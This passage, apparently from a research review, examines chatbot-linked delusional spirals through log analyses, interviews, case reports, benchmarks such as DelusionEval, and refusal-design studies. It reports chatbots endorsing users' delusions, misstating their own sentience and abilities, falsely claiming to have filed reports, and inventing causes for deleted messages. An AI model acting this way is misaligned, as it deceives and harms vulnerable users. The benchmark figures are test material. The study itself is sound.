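log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁ × z₁ + β₂ × z₂

where z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier messages and z₂ that of the user's own. The baseline α applies when there has been no recent delusional message, and each β measures how strongly that kind of influence acts. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages. Each z changes from turn to turn:

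new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + delusional messages since the last turn)

A large λ makes the influence fade quickly. The influence halves every ln 2 ÷ λ turns (its half-life). It builds up if delusional messages arrive faster than their influence fades.

The percentages in the next table follow from the published estimates for a typical user. They compare a conversation with no recent delusional messages to one where a delusional message has just appeared.

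| Influence | Chance that the next message is delusional | Half-life in turns | Average influence across the logs, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | Rises from 7% to 21% | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | Rises from 7% to 17% | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| Chatbot on user | Rises from 5% to 8% | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | Rises from 5% to 10% | 2.40 | 0.39 |

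A delusional message from the user has the largest immediate effect on the chatbot's replies, but that effect has almost disappeared by the third reply. The chatbot's own earlier delusional messages have a slightly smaller effect at first, but it lasts much longer and so accumulates. In about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, this effect alone had raised the odds of a delusional reply at least 7.4-fold. Users' own earlier messages raised their odds of writing a delusional message by that much in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. The chatbot's lasting effect on itself is consistent with how chatbots work, because the model's input includes its own earlier replies.

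Mehta and colleagues also measured how long each kind of influence tended to stay high after it rose. They could detect the increase for 17 messages in the chatbot's influence on itself, 10 in the user's influence on themselves, 9 in the chatbot's influence on the user and 4 in the user's influence on the chatbot. "Long-lasting" therefore refers to part of one conversation. Their model starts from zero with every new chat, so it cannot show whether saved memories carry a delusion from one week to the next.

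To test whether the chatbot affected the user at all, the team removed the chatbot's influence from the statistical model and fitted it again. The fit became much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 on 3 degrees of freedom), so the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's next message even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. With about 181,000 user messages, even a very small effect would have passed this test. The estimated effect of 5 to 8 per cent is modest for a single message, but some of these people exchanged tens of thousands of messages.

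The team acknowledges that prediction over time does not prove cause. If a conversation spends an hour on a user's cosmic mission, both sides will write delusional messages throughout, and each side's messages will predict the other's. The labels may add to the problem, because the language model that assigned them was also given the three preceding messages. A delusional reply from the chatbot could therefore have affected how an ambiguous answer from the user was labelled. A pasted description of a persona might also keep a chatbot on the same theme for hours, which the statistical model would count as the chatbot's influence on itself.

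The sycophantic chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation would agree with the user's doubts as readily as with her delusions. If the result from the logs holds, a real chatbot also tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, so it may keep defending the belief after the user begins to doubt it.

This model, too, has no separate category for refusals. It groups them with corrections and unrelated replies, such as recipes, as messages that did not endorse a delusion, so it cannot show whether refusing makes the user's next message more or less delusional. Mehta and colleagues suggest studying refusals and corrections in further work.

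### What users said in interviews

Interviews can fill in some of what transcripts leave out. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had experienced such a spiral. The participants came from an online community for people who have had this experience, and each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes, according to a conference poster on the same interviews, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026). The interviews began in November 2025, and the team had spoken to 15 people by April 2026, but it has reported only on the first nine.

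Participants often started with practical tasks. One began by using the chatbot "as a resource tool" and moved on to "emotional venting". Others worked with it on physics, cryptography or philosophy, and its approval sometimes led them to treat it as an "intellectual authority". Several came to believe that it was sentient. Some rejected the concerns of relatives and friends, publicised their work or sought patents. The consequences included lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships.

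Yang and colleagues list no themes about refusals or malfunctions, but two remarks are relevant to how people explain a chatbot's behaviour. One participant said, "I tried to get it to help me analyze the spiral." A chatbot can summarise a conversation that is still in its context, which might help, but its account of why it wrote what it did would be no more reliable than the confession ChatGPT gave Torres.

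The other remark described the chatbot as "planting seeds of grandiosity". This may be a figure of speech, but if the participant meant it literally, they still saw a purpose behind the chatbot's words after giving up the belief.

### The 185 reports

The largest collection of reports comes from a form on the Human Line's website, which received 237 responses between August 2025 and February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the 185 that remained after removing duplicates and responses with too little detail. Of these, 95 came from affected users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Two raters with clinical experience read each report, and a third settled disagreements.

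The raters judged that 102 of the 185 reports clearly described delusions. Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 35 persecutory ones, and some involved both. In 47, the person believed the AI was conscious. The chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102. Only 3 of the 185 reports mentioned that a chatbot had challenged a belief, but people reporting harm have little reason to mention such challenges.

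The raters had difficulty deciding what counted as a delusion. Their initial kappa for delusions was 0.52, partly because many reports were short and gave no indication of how firmly the person held the belief. The kappa for persecutory beliefs was higher, at 0.65.

The questions probably influenced the totals. The form for relatives and friends included a direct question about whether the person had said the AI was "conscious, alive, or a real person", and 46 per cent of these reports described such a belief, compared with 17 per cent of users' own reports. The form had no question about persecutory beliefs, or about refusals, errors or changes in the chatbot, so relatives and friends would have had to mention these unprompted. The count of 35 persecutory cases may therefore be too low, and the paper does not show how many began with something the chatbot did.

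Across all reports, 32 per cent mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis, but this figure was affected by the form for relatives, which did not ask about diagnoses. Among users who reported on themselves, 55 per cent mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis, and 8 per cent had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder.

Only 86 reports gave a date for when the harm began, and most of those dates fall between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues suggest that this may simply reflect growing use of chatbots. They also note that the sycophantic GPT-4o update and memory across chats were both introduced in April. The removal of GPT-4o in August and the secret routing in September fall in the same period, so the dates are about as consistent with harm from unexplained changes as with harm from flattery.

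The timing of press coverage and of the study could also explain the peak in mid-2025 more simply. The press began to cover these cases in the spring and summer of 2025, and the reports in the study start in August of that year. People who had been ill in 2023 were less likely to hear of the form or connect their illness with a chatbot, and many who became ill in early 2026 had not yet had time to respond. The peak would therefore appear even if the true rate had been rising steadily.

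Two of the researchers, Morrin and Thomas Pollak, have received funding from OpenAI for separate work on mental health. Another author, Etienne Brisson, is from the Human Line, but researchers at King's College London coded the reports independently of the group.

### Who is missing from these samples

These four studies do not independently confirm one another. Mehta and colleagues analysed the same 19 people as Moore's team, and many of those people came from the Human Line, which also supplied the 185 reports. The nine interviewees came from a similar online community. If the Human Line attracts people with grandiose beliefs about science or conscious AI, those beliefs will dominate every study that recruits there.

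People usually join such a group after deciding that a chatbot misled them. Someone who still believes that OpenAI is silencing their chatbot's persona would fit in better with the Flamekeepers and Mirrorwalkers, and has little reason to give a chat log to researchers who would call the belief a delusion. The samples may therefore miss the people whose beliefs are most self-sealing.

Reports from relatives include some people who have not recovered. Of the 90 reports by relatives and others, 24 described ongoing symptoms, compared with 6 of the 95 from users themselves. But relatives seldom see the user's screen, and may not know that a message vanished or that the chatbot's voice changed overnight.

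## Controlled tests of chatbots and their users

Chat logs show what one chatbot wrote to one person, but not what another chatbot would have written in its place. Researchers can find that out with controlled tests, in which they decide what a chatbot receives and score its replies. Some tests send a single message. Others have a second language model play the user for a whole conversation, or replay the start of a real conversation and let a new model write the next reply. These tests measure how chatbots behave, but measuring how the replies affect someone's beliefs requires experiments with people.

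There is little research of either kind on delusions. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found 119 articles, of which only 7 were mainly about "AI psychosis", and it describes that group as heavily conceptual.

### Single prompts

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, 2026), published in JAMA Psychiatry, tested how three versions of ChatGPT responded to statements that a person with psychosis might plausibly type. The researchers wrote 79 such statements, covering delusions, suspicion, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised speech, and paired each with a control statement of similar length and structure but no psychotic content. In late August 2025 they sent every statement once, in a fresh chat, to the free version, to GPT-4o and to GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying users. Two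 clinicians rated the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had written them.

All three versions did much worse on the psychotic statements. The odds of a worse rating were about 26 times as high for psychotic statements as for control statements with the free version, and about 8.5 times as high with GPT-5 Auto. When the team analysed each version separately, the ratios were 43 for the free version, 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5 Auto.

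The study's preprint and a news report, *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026), both describe the first result as "26 times more likely", but the figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Suppose 10 per cent of replies to control statements were poor, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 26 gives 26 to 9, or a probability of 74 per cent, so a poor reply would be about seven times as likely. On the same assumption, 49 per cent of GPT-5 Auto's replies would be poor.

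Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that GPT-4o and GPT-5 did not differ statistically, although OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as safer. A real improvement is still possible, because the margins of error are wide, from 6 to 37 for GPT-4o and from 4 to 21 for GPT-5 Auto.

These ratios also measure more than agreement with delusions. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), a good reply to a psychotic statement has to recognise the problem, avoid reinforcing it, acknowledge the urgency and suggest where to get help. ChatGPT could therefore get a poor rating without endorsing the delusion, whereas a reply to an ordinary statement only has to be sensible. The clinicians could also see which statements were psychotic, which may have made them stricter. However, the data published with the study (2025) show that when the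 two raters differed by one point, the team used the more favourable rating.

Chatbots gave worse replies to grandiose and disorganised statements than to delusional ones, perhaps because a grandiose claim can sound like good news, which chatbots tend to praise. The team treats this result as exploratory because each category had only about 16 statements.

Jutla thinks single prompts may underestimate the problem, because models tend to perform worse in long conversations. In *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT as a digital advisor*, twenty doctors and psychologists held conversations with ChatGPT while playing German-speaking patients with depression, psychosis or an adjustment disorder. They rated its replies above 8 out of 10 for appropriateness overall, but lower in the psychosis scenario. Because the clinicians were acting, their ratings can't show whether the replies would strengthen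 the beliefs of a real patient.

### Simulated users

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used one language model as the user and another as the chatbot in 16-turn conversations. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 combine features from 40 published accounts of real cases into 30 fictional people. Each believed that the chatbot was a devoted partner, that it was conscious, or that they had a divine mission. They grew more distressed as the conversation went on, and in the last four turns they hinted at suicide, self-harm or violence. To separate the effect of the delusion from that of the distress, the team also ran a matching conversation for each person with the same distress but no delusion.

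The test covered 4,200 conversations with six models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 per cent of their replies, Llama-3.3-70B in 41 per cent, and three smaller models in 53 to 61 per cent. Anyone can download the last four models and run them without a company's filters. In the conversations without a delusion, every model stayed below 6 per cent.

A delusion also made the smaller models less likely to suggest help, whereas the two commercial models and Llama-3.3-70B suggested it more often. OLMo-3-7B, one of the smaller models, suggested help at least once during the dangerous last four turns in 66 per cent of the conversations about distress alone, but in only 22 per cent of those with a delusion. It still detected the distress. When the team asked the models to assess the user before replying, they reported moderate distress in at least 88 per cent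 of these turns, even with a delusion present. *Sensing but not alerting* (Nouyed, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap between detection and response in ChatGPT's handling of simulated skin patients.

Aquilina and colleagues suspect that each unchallenged premise makes it harder for a chatbot to change course, an effect they call "narrative debt". In delusional conversations, chatbots tended to suggest help less often when they accepted the user's premises for longer runs (a correlation of −0.44). In conversations about distress alone, longer runs were associated with slightly more suggestions of help (+0.26). Differences between models may explain part of this, since the models that accepted the most premises also tended to suggest help least.

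The fictional users who believed the chatbot was conscious are the closest match to people who treat odd behaviour as evidence. The team instructed them to cite particular replies as proof, with lines such as "a normal chatbot wouldn't have said that", and later to look for coded messages. Because the team scripted this reaction, the test shows how chatbots answer people who reason this way but doesn't measure how common such reasoning is. The team also instructed every deluded user never to correct the chatbot's claims about itself, and allowed them to resist offers of help. None of them had a persecutory belief, and the team staged no errors or vanished messages.

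The 40 source accounts included those of Eugene Torres, Alexander Taylor, Stein-Erik Soelberg and Ms A. The fictional users therefore share the biases of the press and case reports, and their conversations are not independent evidence of what delusional conversations are typically like.

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, tracked changes in simulated users' language. They matched 1,166 Reddit users who had posted at least 100 times in forums on subjects such as paranoia, hearing voices and feelings of unreality with people from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. GPT-5-nano imitated each person using five posts, then chatted for 34 turns with GPT-5 or one of two small models. A classifier gave each message a "DelusionScore" between 0 and 1. The score rose by about 0.02 a turn in the first group and fell by just over 0.01 a turn in the comparison group.

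The direction of this change is more believable than its size. The average score in the first group's conversations with GPT-5 was 0.75. If the score had risen steadily by the reported 0.021 a turn, it would have ended near 1.1, above the maximum. The classifier had also learnt to tell the two kinds of forum apart, so its scores partly measure the topic. Some of the forums concern depersonalisation, in which people feel unreal but usually know that it is only a feeling.

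The score for one theme, with keywords such as "watched", "silenced", "flagged" and "banned", rose in conversations with all three chatbots. This theme looks like the suspicion that a company is suppressing someone. However, the simulated users were imitating posts from April 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so no chatbot's refusal had prompted the original fears. As in Dohnány and colleagues' missed-lunch simulation, the simulated user may also have drifted with the conversation in a way a person would not.

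Two other projects used simulated users. Weilnhammer and colleagues (2026), cited in *DelusionEval*, paired chatbots with users with particular psychological profiles and described "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", though delusions were not their main focus. In an earlier and much cheaper test, *AI Induced Psychosis* (Hua, 2025), Grok-4 played a user with psychosis who sent 12 messages to each of eleven models. Grok-4 also graded the replies, so any blind spot it had would have affected both the messages and the grades.

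### Replayed conversations

*DelusionEval* tests models on 589 extracts from real users' chatbot conversations. The extracts average about 19 messages and come from 18 of the people whose logs Moore's team had analysed. The tested model receives the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. GPT-5.1 then scores this reply for a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. The software discards the reply and returns to the original log for the user's next message, so the user never responds to anything the tested model wrote.

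GPT-4o's replies showed delusional behaviour 50.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15.6 per cent for GPT-5.4. These figures combine four behaviours. The table shows three of them separately, along with how often each model discouraged self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misstated its own abilities | Used mystical or metaphysical themes | Discouraged self-harm |
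|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 36.9% | 80.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 5.1% | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 19.1% | 51.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 36.9% | 68.5% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.3% | 85.3% | 37.4% |
| Replies in the original logs | 85.4% | 86.0% | 92.6% | 28.0% |

Most of GPT-5.4's 15.6 per cent comes from mystical talk, and the model hardly ever endorsed a delusion outright. Its low rate of misstating its own abilities is also encouraging, although automatic scores for this behaviour were unreliable in the original logs. The judge in the replay test was also an OpenAI model, and it may have favoured replies that resembled its own. OpenAI and Google helped to fund the work.

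The bottom row makes every model look better than it should. The researchers chose extracts in which the original chatbot had shown the behaviour, so a fresh reply would probably show it less often, whichever model wrote it. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, which scored 86.2 per cent, but it scored 50.3 per cent when the team ran it again. The original chats may also have included system prompts or saved memories that the replay lacked. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the repeat run of GPT-4o is fairer and still shows a large improvement.

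Newer and larger models were not always better. GPT-4o showed more delusional behaviour than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32.3 per cent, and the small GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.4, at 11.2 per cent. Letting models reason before they answered made little difference. One Qwen model's written reasoning often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction or roleplay. In one case it reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story the user's love made it alive.

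Longer conversations made GPT-5.4 less safe. Every 100 earlier messages added to a conversation raised the chatbot's rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, after the team allowed for how often it had already shown such behaviour. With 350 additional messages, it failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1 per cent of cases, up from 30.0. Since some conversations in the logs were far longer than this, scores based on 20 messages probably underestimate the unsafe behaviour that the heaviest users encountered.

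In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested how conversation history affects chatbots' replies. They gave five models different amounts of a single simulated conversation in which a delusion gradually escalated, and human raters coded the replies. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro formed a high-risk group, clearly separate from the other two models. Using the same conversation for every model makes the comparison fair, but the results may not apply to other delusions.

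Whether a chatbot endorses a delusion may depend as much on who wrote the earlier replies as on how many there were. Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5 per cent of its replies to Aquilina's simulated users, but endorsed them in 11.9 per cent of its replies in *DelusionEval*. The tests used different judges and definitions, which could account for the gap. Another likely reason is that Claude wrote all the chatbot's replies in the simulated conversations, but in *DelusionEval*'s replay it took over from a chatbot that had already agreed with the user many times.

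The same thing happens when a company changes the model in the middle of a chat. GPT-5.4 would take over a conversation in which GPT-4o had already accepted the user's theory and given itself a name, and would answer very differently. A good score in the replay test therefore often means a sharp break with the earlier replies. A user who believed in the persona might think the safer reply meant that it had disappeared, or take the reply as proof that somebody had silenced it. The test can't show whether this would happen, because the user's next message comes from the old log.

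*DelusionEval* also used an automatic classifier to count refusals and disclaimers. Across all models, 5.4 per cent of replies were refusals and 6.5 per cent were disclaimers. Refusals rose to 18.4 per cent in the extracts chosen for mystical or metaphysical themes. If the same is true outside the test, chatbots will refuse people who believe they have awakened an AI unusually often. These people could notice that one subject brings more refusals than others, even though anyone who raised it would be refused as often.

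### ChatGPT's website and its programming interface

Most automated tests send text directly to a model through its API, the programming interface that software developers use. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) checked in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* whether this gives the same results as the ChatGPT website. They wrote up tests based on 14 opening messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, UFOs and delusions of grandeur. For each message, another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, once through the API and once on the website, which made 56 conversations. Research assistants copied the website messages across by hand. Two people graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, such as disagreeing and suggesting outside help.

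GPT-4o was nearly twice as harmful through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved worse on the website, though the difference was smaller. Outside researchers therefore can't correct API results by assuming the website is always safer or always more dangerous.

The website adds its own system prompt and filters, and it may route a message to another model. OpenAI's secret routing could explain part of the result for GPT-4o. Users discovered the routing in late September 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues ran their API tests in early October. If the website tests took place around then, a safer model may have written some of the replies that seemed to come from GPT-4o. Kirgis and colleagues note that researchers cannot automatically test the router on a large scale.

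This is a particular problem for studying unexplained behaviour, because API tests leave out the parts that can make messages vanish or change a chatbot's manner mid-chat. Thousands of API tests would have missed the "David Mayer" error, for example.

On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. Shen had found no clear difference between the two models using single prompts, also sent through the website. The results may differ because twenty turns give GPT-4o more chances to escalate, and the two studies also scored different things. GPT-5 still showed almost one instance of sycophancy per turn. In one conversation, the simulated user kept typing while claiming to be travelling in an ambulance and then to be at the hospital, and GPT-5 simply responded positively.

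The audit was small, and the two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41). The team used temporary chats, so it could not test the effect of saved memories.

Its most striking result was a reversal from an earlier test of GPT-5 through the API. In August 2025, that test had found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, the same 14 opening messages produced roughly the opposite ratio. The model's name in the API ended in "latest", so developers could expect it to change, but they couldn't tell from the name when it had.

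Scores like these soon go out of date. The models in *DelusionEval* and *Lost in Delusion* were all available by May 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer ones since. ChatGPT's rate in December 2026 could therefore be higher or lower than GPT-5.4's 15.6 per cent.

### Experiments with people

Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran experiments, published in *Science*, to find out whether sycophancy affects people, since a reader can ignore even a terrible reply from a chatbot. According to the paper's title, which *DelusionEval* cites, sycophantic AI "decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence". Prosocial intentions are plans to act in ways that benefit other people. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), also cited in *DelusionEval*, report that sycophantic AI makes contact with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time.

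Both effects could make delusions harder to correct, although neither result is about delusions. Someone who depends on a chatbot and finds friends tiring has fewer chances to hear another explanation for a strange reply. Chandra and colleagues assumed in their model that the user talked to nobody else, and these experiments suggest that sycophancy might contribute to that isolation.

Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which long chats with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in particular conspiracy theories by around 20 per cent. The effect lasted more than two months. A reduction of that size would take someone from 80 per cent sure to 64 per cent sure, which leaves most of the belief in place but is still a substantial change for a conversation with software.

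A chatbot that can argue people out of a conspiracy theory could presumably also be used to argue them into one. FitzGerald and colleagues cite a study in which researchers got many leading chatbots to produce disinformation, for example about vaccines and autism. The study shows that these chatbots will write disinformation if prompted, but not that readers come to believe it.

Results from healthy volunteers may not apply to patients, and a conspiracy theory is not necessarily a delusion. A patient might dismiss arguments that persuade a volunteer, or take them as proof that the chatbot had joined the plot. Sycophancy might also affect patients more strongly. Studies of volunteers could therefore overestimate how well corrections work and underestimate the harm from sycophancy.

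FitzGerald and colleagues tested chatbots, not people. In November 2024 they posed as a casually curious user and asked versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok about nine conspiracy theories, with questions such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" The safeguards varied greatly between chatbots and between theories. Companies seemed especially careful about racist theories and about national traumas such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. These models are now very old, but uneven safeguards could still mislead a suspicious user. If a chatbot freely discusses Kennedy's assassination but refuses to discuss another theory, the refusal may look like a sign that the second theory is true, when the company may just have been more worried about embarrassment over that subject.

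The paper warns that bluntly shutting down a line of questioning may do nearly as much harm as endorsing a conspiracy theory. The team did not measure how readers reacted, so this is an argument rather than a finding. It rests partly on a 2010 study in which correcting false political beliefs sometimes strengthened them. However, the paper also cites research in which fact checks helped, and Costello's result is consistent with that research. Evidence about corrections is also a weak guide to the effects of bare refusals, which, unlike corrections, give the reader no reason to change their mind.

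### The reaction that these tests do not measure

None of these tests measures how a user with delusions interprets a refusal or a malfunction. The simulated users follow a script, the replayed users' messages come unchanged from old logs, and the experiments with volunteers concern agreement and argument. *Lost in Delusion* comes closest, but the researchers wrote the believer's interpretation in advance.

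A first experiment could give volunteers a questionnaire on paranoia and then a task to do with a chatbot. The software would randomly give each volunteer a normal answer, an unexplained refusal or a message that appears and then vanishes. The researchers would ask what the volunteers thought had happened, how sure they were and whether anyone had intended it. They could then give the ordinary explanation and ask again. If people with higher paranoia scores were more likely to see an intention behind the refusal, and kept that view after the explanation, this would suggest that unexplained behaviour is more dangerous than present evidence indicates. If nearly everyone blamed the software, there would be less reason to worry, at least about people who are well.

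The same experiment would be much harder to justify with patients. A staged malfunction might feed a delusion. Researchers also normally tell participants afterwards about any deception, so they would have to tell someone who already suspected interference that people had been secretly controlling what the chatbot showed them.

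## Design choices for refusals, warnings and long conversations

When a chatbot refuses a request or changes its manner, the company decides how much of the cause to show the user. Researchers have tested different wordings of refusals on volunteers and have tested instructions about delusions in simulated conversations. Lasting warnings, notices of a model switch, memory controls and breaks are still either proposals or features that companies introduced without publishing how they affect users' beliefs.

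### Refusals that give a reason

A chatbot that says only "I can't help with that" leaves the user to guess why. If it gives the ordinary reason when it refuses, the user has another explanation before settling on the idea that something is being suppressed.

For *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people in the United States to each put eight questions to chatbots and rate the replies, which GPT-4o had written in advance. Participants imagined an innocent motive for half the questions and a harmful one for the other half. Some replies answered in full, and the rest refused in one of four ways. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the published estimates.

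| Reply | Open about its decision | Frustrating | Disturbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.35 | 2.30 | 1.88 |
| Vague answer that hides the refusal | 4.41 | 3.41 | 2.14 |
| Refusal with a reason | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.08 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | 3.58 | 4.57 | 2.98 |
| Bare refusal | 2.72 | 5.15 | 3.46 |

Adding a reason to a refusal raised its openness rating by about 1.5 points, but lowered frustration by only 0.5 and disturbance by 0.4. Openness is probably the most relevant measure, because a suspicious user thinks the company is hiding its motive. However, the participants were role-playing, and the researchers did not ask them why they thought the chatbot had refused.

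The vague answer would be a bad choice for a suspicious user, although Zheng and colleagues recommend it and people disliked it least. Participants rated it about as open as a refusal with a reason, but it creates what the researchers call an "illusion of compliance". If the user later learns what the chatbot left out, she will have real evidence that it conceals things.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who use chatbots for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. One user had come to prefer blunt refusals because "they're easy to identify". She used the word "camouflaged" for gentler refusals, which change the subject in the middle of a friendly reply.

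Giving a reason for a refusal may help less when people see it often. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions with an AI system's replies. People saw zero, two or four refusals, which came with or without a reason. Among people who saw two, a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who saw four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. The solvent user, who kept asking a blocked question, would have read the same sentence every time and might have started to think it was scripted.

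The reasons given in that experiment were that the system had found too little information or conflicting information. People may find a safety rule harder to accept as a reason. Some refusals also appear to give a reason but don't explain why the chatbot refused that particular message, such as those that state a general moral principle. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a classification of refusal wordings, distinguishes such principles from explanations specific to the request and from statements that the request was wrong.

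The reason a chatbot gives for a refusal must also be true. One of Tang's interviewees liked the wording used by Replika, a companion app: "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic". This wording places the blame on the software rather than the user. But if a fixed rule blocked the message, the explanation is invented, and a user who reads it for a year has good reason to doubt it.

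The language model often has no record of what a filter did, so the filter's own software should generate the notice. The user who asked about a solvent might have seen "An automatic filter blocked this question because it mentions a hazardous chemical. It blocks such questions for everyone." The notice should also say that no person read the message, but only if the company knows this is true.

The main objection to giving detailed reasons for a refusal is that they help people get round filters. Someone who learns which word triggered a block can try again without it, and once people knew that "David Mayer" stopped ChatGPT, they could stop it on purpose. Naming the subject but not the exact trigger reveals much less. A determined person can find the trigger by trial and error anyway, but an alarmed user is unlikely to test for it calmly.

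### Explained moderation on Reddit

Social media companies have explained their decisions to users for much longer than chatbot companies have. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) followed 9.3 million Reddit users through 11.8 million moderation events between 2021 and 2025, using the comments in which moderators explain why they removed something. The team compared notices from automatic accounts, individual moderators and shared "modteam" accounts, which post on behalf of a group without naming anyone.

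Automatic notices led to the smallest drop in posting and the most compliance, while notices from shared accounts led to the largest drop. Zhou and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the impersonal, institutional voice of the shared-account notices. These results suggest that a chatbot company should say plainly that a program made the decision and avoid an anonymous "we". A user may find it harder to see a grudge in an automatic rule than in a decision by unnamed staff.

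The evidence for this is indirect. The violations that automatic accounts handle may be more trivial, and users mind those less. Zhou and colleagues defined compliance as neither withdrawing nor breaking the rules again, so the compliance result partly repeats the result on posting. In all three groups, the typical user had no further removals. The data cover only explained removals, so they can't show whether these work better than unexplained ones.

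The wording results should make designers cautious. Longer explanations, direct address and community statistics reduced resistance in routine cases, but could backfire after serious violations. Of the 480 combinations of wording and circumstance tested, only 33 held up after correction for the number of tests. The solvent user would have reasoned better if she had known how often the filter refuses other people, but the risk of backfiring suggests that quoting the figure might not calm someone who feels accused.

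### Warnings and model switches that stay visible

When a filter removes a reply, the software could leave a line in its place saying that an automatic check removed a message, and when. Eugene Torres could then have shown his mother the line, and the exported transcript would have recorded it. It would also have been harder for ChatGPT to attribute the disappearance to "the Pattern". No test of such a line has been published, and it could have a drawback, since a frightened person can return to a permanent line in the conversation, photograph it and study it.

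Some of Anthropic's Claude models can end a conversation. A lasting notice then reads "Claude has ended this chat", with buttons to start a new chat or give feedback. The user can also edit an earlier message and continue from there. This makes clear what happened and what the user can still do, but the notice gives no reason, so someone attached to a persona could take it as a personal rejection.

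A notice beside the reply would help users whose chatbot suddenly sounds different because it has switched models. In September 2025, people had to examine technical data to find out that ChatGPT was switching models. Olisaeloka and colleagues propose that chatbots explain when and why their safeguards activate, which would include such switches.

But a model switch triggered by distress is hard to explain to the user. The notice "A different model answered because your message suggested distress" is honest, but it also tells the user that a program has assessed her state of mind. A user who believes that the company keeps taking her companion away may take the notice as confirmation, because it appears whenever she writes with feeling. A vaguer notice would be less insulting but would explain less. Companies could show users different versions at random and ask them the next day what they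 thought had happened.

Explaining the rule before it first applies might be better still. The users and professionals Tang interviewed wanted chatbots to describe their limits at the start, and one user asked for something "as close as informed consent". A suspicious person can dismiss an explanation given after a refusal as a cover story, which is harder to do if she read the same explanation a month earlier.

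### "I don't know why I did that"

When a chatbot says it doesn't know why something happened, it avoids giving the user an invented cause to build beliefs on. If ChatGPT had told Torres that it had no record of a deleted message, it would not have confirmed that he had an enemy, though he might still have suspected one.

In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, participants recognised that false answers were less accurate than true ones, yet were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, by roughly one and a half points on a five-point scale. Developers who train a model on such ratings may teach it to invent a confident answer when "I don't know" would be correct.

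A bare "I don't know why I said that" can also sound eerie, and might suggest to some users that something else is controlling the chatbot. Adding the likely causes would be safer, for example "I can't see what happened to that message. A dropped connection or an automatic filter could each do this." In the simulations by Shimgekar and colleagues, one sample reply to a user worried about forum moderators is similar: "I don't have any way to confirm moderator intent." Nobody has yet published an experiment on whether such replies reassure people.

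### Claims of sentience and false reports

On the Stanford page for their study of chat logs, Moore and his team recommend that general-purpose chatbots not misrepresent their sentience or abilities, or express romantic or platonic attachment to users. All 19 people in the study had received messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its sentience or abilities.

False claims about abilities are the easier problem to fix. A chatbot should say that it has sent a report only when the software confirms that it did, and otherwise point to a form that reaches the company's staff. Allan Brooks would then have known that nobody at OpenAI was reading about his case. This rule has few drawbacks, but it helps only if someone responds to the submitted forms.

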